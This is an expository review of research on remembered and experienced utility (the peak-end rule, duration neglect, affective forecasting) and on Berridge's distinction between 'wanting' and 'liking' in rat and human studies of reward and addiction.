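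Giving a rating every minute might have made the worst and last moments more memorable. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead, and the peak-end average of these estimates predicted the patients' later ratings just as well, with a correlation of 0.71. The doctors neglected duration too. Their opinions afterwards on whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

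### Choosing more pain over less

If memories leave out duration and guide the next choice, people should sometimes choose extra pain. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993) with 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water by about one degree. Half the students had the short trial first. The students used a row of lights to show their discomfort from moment to moment, on a scale from 0 to 14. The experimenter had told them to expect three trials, and after the second she let them choose which one to repeat.

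The following scores are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern for students who felt the warming. Each score is the average pain over ten seconds.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in each ten seconds | 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 4 |
| Total pain | 41 | 58 |
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 |
| Final moment | 8 | 4 |
| Average of worst and final | 8 | 6 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus 17 more points. But a student who remembers only the worst and final moments will remember the long trial as milder and choose to repeat it.

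Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt milder, as the peak-end rule predicts. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Their average discomfort had fallen from 8.5 to 4.4, which was still clearly unpleasant. The other 11 felt little or no improvement, and only five of them chose it. In a repeat of the experiment without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. The experiments show a strong pull towards the worse option in this situation. Across both, 46 of 69 people chose more pain, compared with about half expected by chance.

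On average, the students judged the relative durations of the trials correctly, although six thought the long trial had been shorter and nine noticed no difference. But they didn't use this knowledge when choosing. Their choices had a correlation of 0.80 with which trial they remembered as causing more discomfort and only 0.16 with which they thought had lasted longer. Most also said, wrongly, that the long trial had been less cold at its worst.

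In interviews, Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that the students had wanted the extra half-minute for the challenge or for the relief of the warmer water. Every participant took his hand out as soon as he could, nobody described the last part of the long trial as pleasant, and the relief afterwards was greater after the short trial. Other people who saw descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side almost always preferred the short one. When they judged such descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. This suggests that people accept temporal monotonicity when they notice that it applies, so it is reasonable to call the students' choice a mistake by their own standards.

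Loud noise gave a similar result. Participants heard, for example, ten seconds of an unpleasant sound at 78 decibels, and the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. When choosing which to hear again, they tended to pick the longer sound, and they did not learn to avoid it over ten decisions. Kahneman and colleagues caution that all these episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain. They suspect that duration neglect also matters in longer, mixed experiences. If a drug gives ten minutes of intense pleasure followed by an hour of mild misery, the total is positive only if the pleasure is, on average, more than six times as intense as the misery. Someone who forgets the durations will compare only the intensities, which may help explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

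### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

A doctor might use the same effect to make a painful examination less off-putting. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients either to the usual procedure or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. The extra time was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what had come before. The patients did not know which version they had, and the staff learned it only in the final stage of the examination.

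Patients who had the extended procedure reported less pain in its final minutes than patients who had the usual one, averaging 1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale. Afterwards they remembered the whole examination as slightly less uncomfortable, rating it 4.4 against 4.9. They also ranked it as less unpleasant than the other patients did when comparing it with experiences such as a visit to the dentist.

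The trial is less clear evidence that patients can suffer more pain in total yet remember it as less. On average the extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer, and the patients who had them happened to report slightly less pain in the early and middle parts too. Multiplying each group's average pain by its average duration gives roughly 97 points for the extended procedure and 99 for the usual one, so the two groups hardly differed in total pain. An individual patient given the extended procedure would still have suffered less if the doctor had removed the instrument at once.

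The practical aim was to get more patients to come back for another colonoscopy. Over a median of about five years, 53 per cent of those who had the extended procedure returned, compared with 48 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. It became statistically significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings. After adjustment, the extended group had about 41 per cent higher odds of returning. The adjustment is reasonable, because fewer patients in the extended group had had a colonoscopy before, and such patients were more likely to return. But the researchers chose these three factors because the factors predicted return in the trial's own data, so the result needs repeating. Patients' memories clearly had some connection with whether they returned. Of those who ranked the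 colonoscopy as the worst experience on their list, 45 per cent came back, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the least bad.

### Is it really the peak and the end?

The cold-water experiment shows that people neglect duration, but it can't show that they attend only to the worst and final moments. In the invented example, the average of all the scores is also lower for the long trial (6.4) than for the short one (6.8). A student who remembered the average pain and ignored how long it lasted would also have chosen the long trial.

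The 2003 trial gives some reason to take this alternative seriously. Patients' ratings of total discomfort correlated at 0.56 with their average pain during the procedure, but only at 0.44 with the peak and 0.33 with the final minutes. Redelmeier and colleagues report the last two separately, so the combination of peak and end might have done better than either. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak-end measure correlated at 0.58 with people's overall evaluations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). It predicted them better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend did, but only about as well as the overall average.

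Alaybek and colleagues regard this as strong support for the peak-end rule, and the rule does predict well. It is weaker evidence about what people store in memory, because an intense peak and a bad ending also raise the average, so the peak-end measure and the average overlap. The evidence for duration neglect is more secure, since the meta-analysis found that the effect of duration was close to zero. Duration neglect may also be the more serious failure for welfare, because total utility is average instant utility multiplied by duration. A person who remembers the average correctly can still prefer an hour of moderate pain to a minute of slightly worse pain.

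Experiments with money suggest a third possibility, that impressions fade continuously as an experience unfolds. For *Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations* (2020), Vestergaard and Schultz scanned the brains of 27 men who watched sequences of gold coins and chose between them. A new coin appeared about every third of a second. An auction beforehand had measured how much each man valued coins of various sizes. In each pair, the coins tended to grow in one sequence and shrink in the other. The shorter sequence had the same coins as the longer one, minus up to four, so it could never be worth more. The men still sometimes chose it, especially when its coins tended to grow.

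Vestergaard and Schultz explained these choices with a *leaky integrator*, a model in which the running total loses a fraction of its value before each new coin is added. If half is lost each time, which is an exaggeration, a declining sequence of coins worth 3, 2 and 1 leaves a final impression of 2.75, though its total is 6. A rising sequence worth 2 and 3 leaves an impression of 4, though its total is 5. The sequence worth less leaves the higher impression because its largest coin came last. Applied to the invented cold-water scores, the same rule leaves an impression of 15.4 for the short trial and 10.7 for the long one, so it also predicts that students will choose the long trial, without giving extra weight to the peak.

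In the scans, activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, accurately tracked the total value of a sequence. Activity in the anterior insula, a region of the cortex, corresponded to the extra penalty for decline. The signal for total value was stronger in men who chose well, and the signal for the penalty was stronger in men who chose badly. These correlations suggest that a person can choose badly even when his brain has registered the correct total, but they do not show that the insula caused the bad choices.

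Duration mattered a great deal in this experiment. During training, when all the coins in both sequences were the same size, the men chose the longer sequence 81 per cent of the time. They had good reason to, because their pay depended on the coins and they had been told to compare two pots of money. Most said afterwards that they had mainly counted the large coins, whereas the cold-water students had not been asked to count anything. The contrast supports the view of Kahneman and colleagues that duration neglect is a failure of attention, which people can avoid when the task makes quantity obvious.

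The weight people give to endings also seems to vary. In nine studies with 569 participants in total, Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, found that people's preferences depended on when the rewards came and when the researchers asked for an evaluation. Kahneman and his co-authors had suspected in 1993 that the opening moments sometimes dominate a memory.

### Predicting enjoyment

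Even a person with a perfect memory must predict whether he will enjoy something next time, because tastes change. Economists disagreed about how well people make these predictions. Gary Becker assumed in his models that consumers correctly foresee how their consumption now will change what they enjoy later. Tibor Scitovsky argued in 1976 that Americans buy too much comfort and too little pleasure, partly because they don't know what they will enjoy.

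In 1992 Kahneman and Jackie Snell tested how well people predict changes in their own tastes. Over a week, participants repeatedly ate ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to the same music. Kahneman and colleagues report that participants could not predict how their liking would change. Most people's general beliefs about taste were not much help either; few know, for example, how much familiarity alone can increase liking.

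People are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not especially happy. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge a long-lasting state by imagining the transition into it. Becoming paraplegic is a catastrophe, but someone who has been paraplegic for years spends most of the day attending to other things. This error resembles duration neglect, because in both cases people judge a long period by a few striking moments.

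The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call this kind of error the *impact bias*, a tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings. They attribute it partly to *focalism*, the tendency to focus on the event and overlook what else will be happening. Someone who imagines losing an election, for example, pictures the defeat but not the work, meals and conversations of the following weeks. They also argue that people underestimate how quickly they will make sense of bad news and recover from it.

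Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent overestimation of intensity came from mismatched questions. A voter asked to predict how happy she will be if her candidate loses may take the question to be about the loss. Later the researcher asks how happy she feels in general, when she may not be thinking about politics. Her two answers would then differ even if she had predicted her reaction to the loss perfectly. When Levine's group asked about the event in both questions, the overestimation shrank. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that Levine's group had overlooked many studies that did not have this problem and still found overestimation.

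Levine's objection is a good one against the claim that people do not know how they will react to an event, but it is less damaging to the claim that they choose badly. A woman deciding whether to move to another city for a job needs to know how she will feel from day to day once she lives there, including when she isn't thinking about the move. Instant utility covers everything she feels at a given moment, so total utility depends on her feelings in general. The objection also doesn't seem to apply to the yogurt experiment, in which the predictions and the later ratings were about the same food.

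### Measuring experience as it happens

If memories and predictions are both unreliable, researchers need to measure feelings closer to when they occur. Kahneman and colleagues think the neutral point helps somewhat in comparing different people's ratings, as it does with temperature. If someone puts each hand in a pail of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral feeling is the same even though the temperatures differ. "Neither pleasant nor unpleasant" may similarly be a fixed point that people can recognise at different times and perhaps share with each other.

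In *moment sampling*, or experience sampling, a beeper or phone prompts people at intervals through the day to record what they are doing and how they feel. They have little to remember and no long period to summarise, so the method avoids errors of memory. But it interrupts people, takes a lot of effort and can easily miss brief or rare events.

Kahneman and four colleagues introduced a cheaper alternative, the *Day Reconstruction Method*, in 2004. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and note when each began and ended, what they were doing and who was with them. They then rate how strongly they felt various emotions during each one. In the first large study, 909 employed women in Texas gave some of their best ratings to socialising and some of their worst to commuting. The ratings still depend on memory, and the peak-end rule could distort any one of them. But researchers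 record the length of each episode separately and can multiply its rating by that length, which corrects for duration neglect. Kahneman and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 1997, to ask people separately for an episode's duration and its average utility.

In 2006 Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed summarizing such data with the *U-index*, the proportion of time that a person spends in episodes whose strongest emotion is negative. It requires fewer assumptions about the rating scale because it depends only on the order of a person's ratings within each episode, so it doesn't matter if one person's 4 is another's 6. However, it treats an hour of mild boredom and an hour of agony as equally bad.

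Researchers have since used moment sampling to test the peak-end rule over much longer periods than a colonoscopy. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, compared 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people with the same people's later judgements of how they had felt over the whole period. Peaks and endings disproportionately influenced these judgements too. The size of the effect depended on whether the later question was general or specific, and on whether the researchers defined the peak and the end as single moments, days or weeks. Scharbert and colleagues therefore suggest that better-worded questions could reduce the bias.

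## How a cue can raise wanting without raising expected pleasure, 2003 to 2023

The students who chose the longer spell in cold water did so because they remembered it as milder. After Wyvell and Berridge injected rats with amphetamine, the rats pressed the lever much harder whenever the light came on. Faulty memory doesn't explain this, because the rats had finished learning about sugar before they received the drug. Berridge and Aldridge used Kahneman's terms to distinguish these two kinds of error.

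They call a choice rational if a person chooses what he expects to like best, even if he turns out to be wrong. Decision utility then equals predicted utility. A choice is irrational if decision utility exceeds predicted utility, meaning that he pursues something more than the pleasure he expects from it justifies. They apply this definition only to choices made for the sake of pleasure, so going to the dentist does not count as irrational.

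Suppose two diners both order the chocolate cake. The first remembers it as better than it was. The second remembers it accurately, but a waiter has just carried a slice past him. With invented scores on a common scale, the two cases look like this:

| | Decision utility | Predicted utility | Experienced utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner with a flattering memory | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Diner who has just smelled the cake | 8 | 3 | 3 |

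Two diners order the cake, and neither enjoys it much. They differ only in what they expected. The first expected to enjoy it because he misremembered how much he had liked it before, so his choice involves no excess "wanting". The second expected little pleasure and ordered it anyway, so a better memory would not help.

### Where the two vocabularies fail to match

"Wanting" is one part of decision utility, and predicted pleasure is another, as the first diner shows. A third diner might order fruit because he is trying to lose weight, which is a cognitive goal, and a fourth might order the cake out of habit. High decision utility is therefore not evidence of "wanting" until an experimenter has ruled out the other parts.

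Decision utility belongs to an outcome that someone could choose, but "wanting" can attach to the cue itself. Berridge and Aldridge mention crack users who scrabble on the kitchen floor for white crumbs even when they know the crumbs are sugar. The crumbs draw them because they resemble crack, and it would be odd to say that sugar crumbs have high decision utility for them as an outcome.

"Liking" also matches experienced utility only loosely. A tongue protrusion is a reaction to a taste at one moment, so it corresponds at best to instant utility, and nothing in the taste reactivity test corresponds to total utility. Researchers nevertheless use the terms interchangeably, as in the title of a 2019 review of heroin and cocaine, *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*.

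### Did amphetamine raise the rats' expectations?

Amphetamine might have made the rats expect unusually good sugar for half a minute whenever the light came on. Their decision utility would then have equalled their predicted utility, and they would have resembled the first diner. Berridge and Aldridge doubt this because the drug stayed in the rats' brains for the whole session, while the frantic pressing came and went with the light. But an expectation could also come and go with the light, so this doesn't settle the matter.

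Amy Tindell, working in Aldridge's laboratory, tried to separate predicted utility from "wanting" by playing rats a ten-second tone and then a one-second click before each sugar pellet. Once a rat knows this sequence, the tone predicts the pellet, so the click adds little information. But the rats poked their noses into the food dish much more during the click. Berridge and Aldridge reasoned that higher predicted utility should strengthen the brain's response to the tone, and that more "wanting" should strengthen its response to the click.

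Tindell recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, downstream of the accumbens. In untreated rats, the neurons tended to fire most to the tone. Either a course of amphetamine some weeks before the test or a single dose just before it shifted the strongest response towards the click, and the two together shifted it furthest. The change appeared the first time the rats heard the signals in their new state. "Liking" reactions to sugar stayed the same or fell slightly.

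This is reasonable evidence that the drug did more than raise expectations, but it depends on the assumption that the tone carries most of the prediction and the click most of the motivation. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) accept in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that the conclusion would be weaker if this assumption were false. It could be false because sugar in one second is a better prospect than sugar in eleven, so the rat's expectation may also be highest at the click.

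### The kappa model

Zhang and colleagues built their model on an older idea about cues. As Berridge recounts in his 2018 review, Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivational features of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that a cue's pull depends on the body's current state, just as food is more pleasant to a hungry person. The smell of a bakery can therefore attract someone more at noon than it did after breakfast, even though they have learned nothing new about bread.

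The model represents the current state by a positive number κ (kappa). It equals 1 when the state is the same as it was during learning. Hunger, a drug or a sensitised dopamine system raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1. For a cue that its reward follows immediately, and whose learned value is V, the model has two forms:

- multiplicative: "wanting" = κ × V
- additive: "wanting" = V + log κ

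In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the learned value of a cue for sugar approaches 1.3, and that of a cue for very salty water approaches −1.3. If amphetamine raises κ to 2, the multiplicative form doubles the sugar cue's pull to 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. If the rat has eaten its fill and κ is 0.2, the pull falls to 0.26. The sugar cue's learned value stays at 1.3 in both cases.

Only the additive form can turn a repulsive cue into an attractive one. With κ at 5, multiplication would change the salt cue's value from −1.3 to −6.5, and the rat would flee from it faster. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, would instead raise the value to 0.31, so the cue would slightly attract the rat. With κ at 2, the additive result would be −0.61, which is still repulsive. The sign changes when κ passes about 3.7.

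A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but Zhang and colleagues reject it because it would reverse the order of similar rewards. Suppose three strengths of salt water have the values −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying each by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, which makes the most unpleasant solution the most attractive. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, so the least unpleasant solution is still the most attractive.

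The full model also covers rewards that come later:

Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Here Ṽ(sₜ) is the "wanting" that a cue triggers at time t, and rₜ is the reward directly linked to that cue. The function r̃ adjusts this reward for the current state, either to κrₜ or to rₜ + log κ. V(sₜ₊₁) is the learned value of whatever comes next, and γ, a number below 1, discounts it for the delay. Since κ acts only on the immediate reward, a drug should amplify the "wanting" triggered by the last cue in a series but not by earlier ones. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, so that Tindell's click normally has a value of 10 and her tone 9. If r̃ is κrₜ, doubling κ from 1 to 2 raises the click's value to 20 but doesn't change the tone's.

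That matches the direction of the shift she found, but it does not explain why the neurons of untreated rats fired most to the tone, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a separate signal for prediction. The additive form also creates a problem if a rat with κ at 5 adds 1.61 to the value of every cue, because a cue that had never predicted anything would rise from 0 to 1.61 and attract the rat more than the salt cue did. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues stipulate that each appetite has its own κ, which mainly affects cues for its own reward. They list how the brain does this as an unsolved problem. They also do not measure κ independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so the model describes changes in "wanting" better than it predicts their size.

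### A cue for a disgusting taste

Salt is useful for testing the model because laboratory rats get plenty of it and have never been short of sodium. An experimenter can therefore put them into a state in which they have learned nothing. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, did this with 12 rats. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of incentive-sensitization theory.)

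A metal lever came out of the chamber wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was three times as salty as the sea, and rats gape when they taste it. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The levers did not control the squirts, so the rats had no practical reason to touch them. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

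Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before, and the rats still ignored the third one.

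Later that day the salt water itself provoked "liking" reactions at 40 times the highest earlier level, which confirmed that the injections had worked. Five days after the test, after the rats had been given free access to salt, the lever lost most of its attraction. They had not tasted the very salty water again.

Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, with tones instead of levers, that found a similar change in the brain. Neurons in the ventral pallidum barely responded to the salt tone at first, but once the rats were short of sodium, they fired at least as much to it as to the sugar tone. Robinson and Berridge examined other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. The salt lever and sodium deficiency together raised Fos to many times its normal level in the front of the accumbens shell. Dayan and Berridge (2014) report in *Model-based and model-free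 Pavlovian reward learning* that deficiency without the lever did not significantly raise Fos in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons.

These results show that a cue's pull can far exceed anything the animal has learned about the reward's value, but not that it exceeded the pleasure the rats expected. More than 80 per cent of the rats licked their lips or paws towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, as rats do when they taste something good. If those reactions reflect an anticipated taste, the lever predicted something pleasant, and the rats "wanted" and "liked" it at the same time. Zhang and colleagues concede that sodium deficiency raises both "wanting" and "liking".

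The overlap is consistent with Edmund Rolls's view that wanting and liking normally share a source. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he also points out that the two can differ in size without having separate mechanisms. For example, if an animal has an even chance of getting fruit juice worth 1, the value motivating it beforehand is 0.5, but the value it then receives is either 1 or 0.

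### Prediction error and habit

The salt experiment is hardest on theories in which a cue's pull is simply its learned value. The best known of these grew out of work by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague in the 1990s, which treated the firing of dopamine neurons as a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In symbols, the error after a cue is

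δ = r + γV(next) − V(cue)

where r is the reward received. The animal then adjusts V(cue) by some fraction of δ. An unexpectedly good reward makes δ positive and raises the cue's value for next time, and a disappointing one lowers it. Dopamine on this view is a teaching signal. In 2003 Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Montague proposed that incentive salience is the learned value V itself, and that dopamine both teaches it and steers action towards cues that have a lot of it.

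For the salt lever, the theory starts with V at about −1.3. When the lever first appears in the new state, the rat has had no error to learn from, so V is still −1.3 and the rat should retreat. No salt follows, which is better than expected, so δ = 0 + 0 − (−1.3) = 1.3. If the rat learns a tenth of the error each time, V rises to −1.17. Further presentations bring V closer to zero but never above it. A defender might treat sodium deficiency as a new situation in which the old value doesn't apply. The rat would then start at zero and ignore the lever, as it ignored the one that predicted nothing. Neither version predicts that the rat will nibble the lever at once.

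The result shows that "wanting" is not the same as learned value, but it is compatible with the idea that dopamine is a teaching signal. An animal could learn V from prediction errors and still adjust it for its current state before acting. Zhang and colleagues use learning from prediction errors as the input to their model, which reduces to that learning when κ is 1.

Habit explains the rats' behaviour no better. A habit in this sense is a direct link between a stimulus and a response, strengthened by past rewards, that involves no idea of the outcome. The only response the rats had practised in front of the salt lever was retreating from it. Another suggestion is that dopamine makes all responses more vigorous, but that would have made the rats retreat faster and nibble the sugar lever harder. Habit is more plausible in other cases. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value*, a 2022 meta-analysis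 of brain scans, cites experiments in which pictures of cigarettes or cues for M&Ms made people consume more even after they'd had their fill. A habit would easily produce this result, but so would a κ that falls with satiety without reaching zero.

### Could the rats have worked it out?

A *model-based* system represents what leads to what and uses this to calculate the value of possible futures. With it, someone who learns that his usual bridge is closed can choose another route without first driving to the river. A *model-free* system stores only values learned from past experience, so someone relying on it would keep driving to the bridge until he had been turned back a few times.

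A rat with a suitable model could reason that the lever predicts salt, that its body needs salt, and therefore that the lever signals something good. Dayan and Berridge accept that the salt result requires some knowledge of this sort. The rat must have stored the fact that the lever predicts saltiness, and not merely that it predicts something bad. But they point out that this explanation is incomplete, because every memory the rat has of intense saltiness is nasty. A planner that looks up the value of an outcome in memory would find only bad values, however well it understood the sequence of events.

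Rats working for a reward do seem not to adjust to a change in its value until they taste it again. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained rats to press a lever for sugar water and then made them averse to it by pairing it with illness. Rats that had tasted the sugar water again since the illness showed little interest in it, but the others kept seeking it. In several earlier experiments, rats newly short of sodium did not work harder for salt until they had tasted it in that state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their own rats avoided this limitation because they had a distinctive cue in front of them, which the mesolimbic system could make attractive without using memories of how salt had tasted.

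Zhang and colleagues grant that some published models with more powerful planning could calculate that salt would now be pleasant. They give two reasons why they think incentive salience is different. First, the cue itself becomes attractive. Animals chew the metal lever even though it has never delivered salt, which makes no sense as part of a plan to get some. Second, the extra wanting disappears when the cue is removed, whereas an animal that had worked out that it needed something should keep looking for it.

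The first reason is stronger. The evidence for the second comes mainly from the amphetamine experiments. In the salt experiment, all the rats stayed within eight centimetres of the lever after it first appeared, and one went to the spot before the lever came out. Robinson and Berridge reply that the slot in the wall is also part of the cue. They may be right, but counting the slot as part of the cue makes it harder to distinguish a lasting goal from an attraction that lasts only while the cue is present.

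Dayan and Berridge call their explanation a model-based form of Pavlovian learning, which is learning which events follow which cues, regardless of what the animal does. The cue brings a particular outcome to mind, and the current state of the body determines what that outcome is worth. "Wanting" therefore partly loses its contrast with prediction, because the cue's pull depends on a prediction of which outcome will follow. But the pull still need not depend on a remembered or calculated prediction of how good that outcome will be.

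Whether dopamine does the revaluing is less certain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) showed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond differently to the taste of salt when a rat is short of sodium. Switching off the accumbens reduced the motivation for salt, but blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite. This is some evidence against the view that incentive salience always acts through dopamine in the accumbens. It does not contradict the lever experiment, because the study measured rats' appetite for salt itself and not their first reaction to an old cue. Other models explain the same behaviour differently. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) makes the usefulness of a food depend on how much of it the body lacks, so salt is aversive to a rat with enough sodium and attractive to one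 that is short of it.

### Rats that return to a shock

The case for "wanting" without expected pleasure is stronger if an animal pursues something that remains unpleasant. Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge reported such a case in 2020, in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They made neurons in the central nucleus of the amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could switch them on. For some rats, they paired the laser with encounters with a rod that gave a painful electric shock.

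Rats normally learn to avoid a rod that shocks them. These rats kept returning to it and shocking themselves, and they also pursued cues associated with the shock. When the experimenters paired the same brain stimulation with either sugar or cocaine instead, the rats pursued only that reward.

The laser stimulation seems to have intensified the rats' motivation, with the situation determining whether that motivation took the form of attraction or fear. If the rats had put up with the shock because the laser felt good, the laser should have made anything it accompanied attractive. It did not make harmless objects attractive, and in a test of learned fear it increased the rats' defensive reactions.

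In *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, Berridge (2023) argues that incentive salience can make an individual desire an outcome that it remembers as bad and predicts will be bad again. This contradicts some theorists, who define desire as merely the prediction of gain because the two so often match. The electrified rod is a better example of such a desire than the salt lever, because the rats had no bodily need that made a shock useful or pleasant. Rats cannot state their expectations, but one that has touched the rod many times has had ample opportunity to learn that it gives a shock.

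The experiment shows that wanting can separate from expected pleasure when a laser stimulates the brain. It does not show how often anything similar happens without a laser, or whether addiction involves the same mechanism. To answer those questions, researchers need to ask people what they expect from a drug and compare their answers with how hard they pursue it.

### "Liking" as a first estimate

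These theories explain how "wanting" could separate from pleasure, but they don't explain what pleasure is for. Dayan offered an account in 2022, in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*. Food matters to an animal mainly because of its effects on the body, which may take hours to appear. By then the animal has done many other things, so it is hard to learn which action produced those effects. Dayan proposes that "liking" provides an immediate but provisional estimate of the food's long-run value.

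An early estimate could lead a learner to count the same benefit twice, once when the food tastes good and again when it nourishes. Dayan borrows a solution from machine learning called *potential-based shaping*. The learner receives a bonus on reaching a promising state and loses it later, so the bonus speeds up learning without changing which course of action is best in the long run. Suppose a berry's sweetness earns a provisional 6, and its nourishment later proves to be worth 2. Ignoring any discount for delay, the learner gets 6 at first, then loses the 6 and gains 2, for a total equal to the berry's actual worth. With a berry that tastes the same but has no nourishment, the learner would also get 6 at first but end up with 0.

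This would explain how an animal could "like" something but be unwilling to work for it. "Liking" reflects the first estimate, while the animal's effort can reflect the corrected one. The account also fits the salt experiment, since salt is worth more to a body that lacks sodium, and a good first estimate should include that.

Dayan's account is harder to reconcile with Kahneman's scheme, which values a moment of pleasure by how good it feels. Dayan treats "liking" as information about something else, and that information can be wrong. Adding up the "liking" of every sweet mouthful would therefore misstate the value of a diet, unless the later corrections were also felt and counted. The account remains a theoretical proposal, and its main strength so far is that it gives "liking" a function that "wanting" does not already serve.

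### An economic model of cue-triggered mistakes

Economists used the distinction well before these later experiments. In the standard theory, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, an addict takes a drug because doing so is part of the best plan available to him, given his tastes and past consumption. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel instead assumed that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that past use makes them more sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that they understand this and try to manage it.

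In the model, a person is always in either a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode he weighs all the consequences and chooses what is best for him. In the hot mode he takes the drug whatever his preferences are. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on how much he has used in the past and on the cues he meets, and those cues depend on how he chooses to spend his time.

Suppose a man in the cold mode is deciding whether to go to a party. The party is worth 5 to him, and taking the drug is worth −20 to him. If he is heavily sensitised, his chance of entering the hot mode might be 40 per cent at the party and 10 per cent at home. Going is then worth 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −3, and staying at home is worth −0.1 × 20 = −2, so he stays at home. If he had used less in the past and the chances were 10 and 2 per cent, going would be worth 3 and staying at home −0.4, so he would go. The model can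 therefore explain why someone tries hard to avoid a drug and then takes it anyway, even if he has not changed his mind about whether it is good for him.

Bernheim and Rangel based the hot mode on dopamine research, including Berridge and Robinson's. They describe the dopamine system as a mechanism for forecasting pleasure, and say that drugs make it greatly exaggerate its forecasts. In Berridge's terms that would be an error of predicted utility in the brain, but he thinks "wanting" can rise without such an error. The disagreement doesn't affect the mathematics, which requires only that drug use in the hot mode does not reflect the person's preferences.

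The model assumes that people can't resist a drug once the hot mode has begun, although people with strong cravings sometimes do. Under this assumption, a tax that raises the drug's price can deter people from deciding to use it in the cold mode, and gives them another reason to avoid its cues. But someone already in the hot mode will buy the drug anyway, so the tax only makes him pay more for his mistake.

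## Whether wanting and liking separate in people, 2002 to 2026

People can rate both how much they crave a drug and how pleasant they find it, so researchers can test whether lowering people's dopamine reduces both ratings or only the craving.

### Lowering and raising dopamine in people

Several laboratories have tried to separate wanting from liking in people by suppressing dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that this reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including addictive drugs, but not how much they said they liked them. Sleepiness or mental dullness alone should have lowered both ratings, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. But the argument depends on there being no drop in pleasure, and a small drop is easy to miss. Researchers also can't remove 99 per cent of a volunteer's dopamine, so these experiments test only whether a moderate loss reduces pleasure.

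Parkinson's disease causes a more serious loss because it gradually destroys dopamine neurons. Some patients become so apathetic that doctors describe them as anhedonic. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which such patients still gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate or vanilla milkshakes. These patients resemble the lesioned rats, which reacted normally to sugar in their mouths but never went looking for it. The evidence is less clear than in rats, because the disease affects more than dopamine and usually damages the accumbens less than the parts of the striatum that control movement.

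Dopamine agonists, which treat Parkinson's disease by acting on dopamine receptors in place of the missing dopamine, can have the opposite effect. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues note in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (2020) that some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, seek sex or take the medicine itself compulsively, often without liking these things any more than before.

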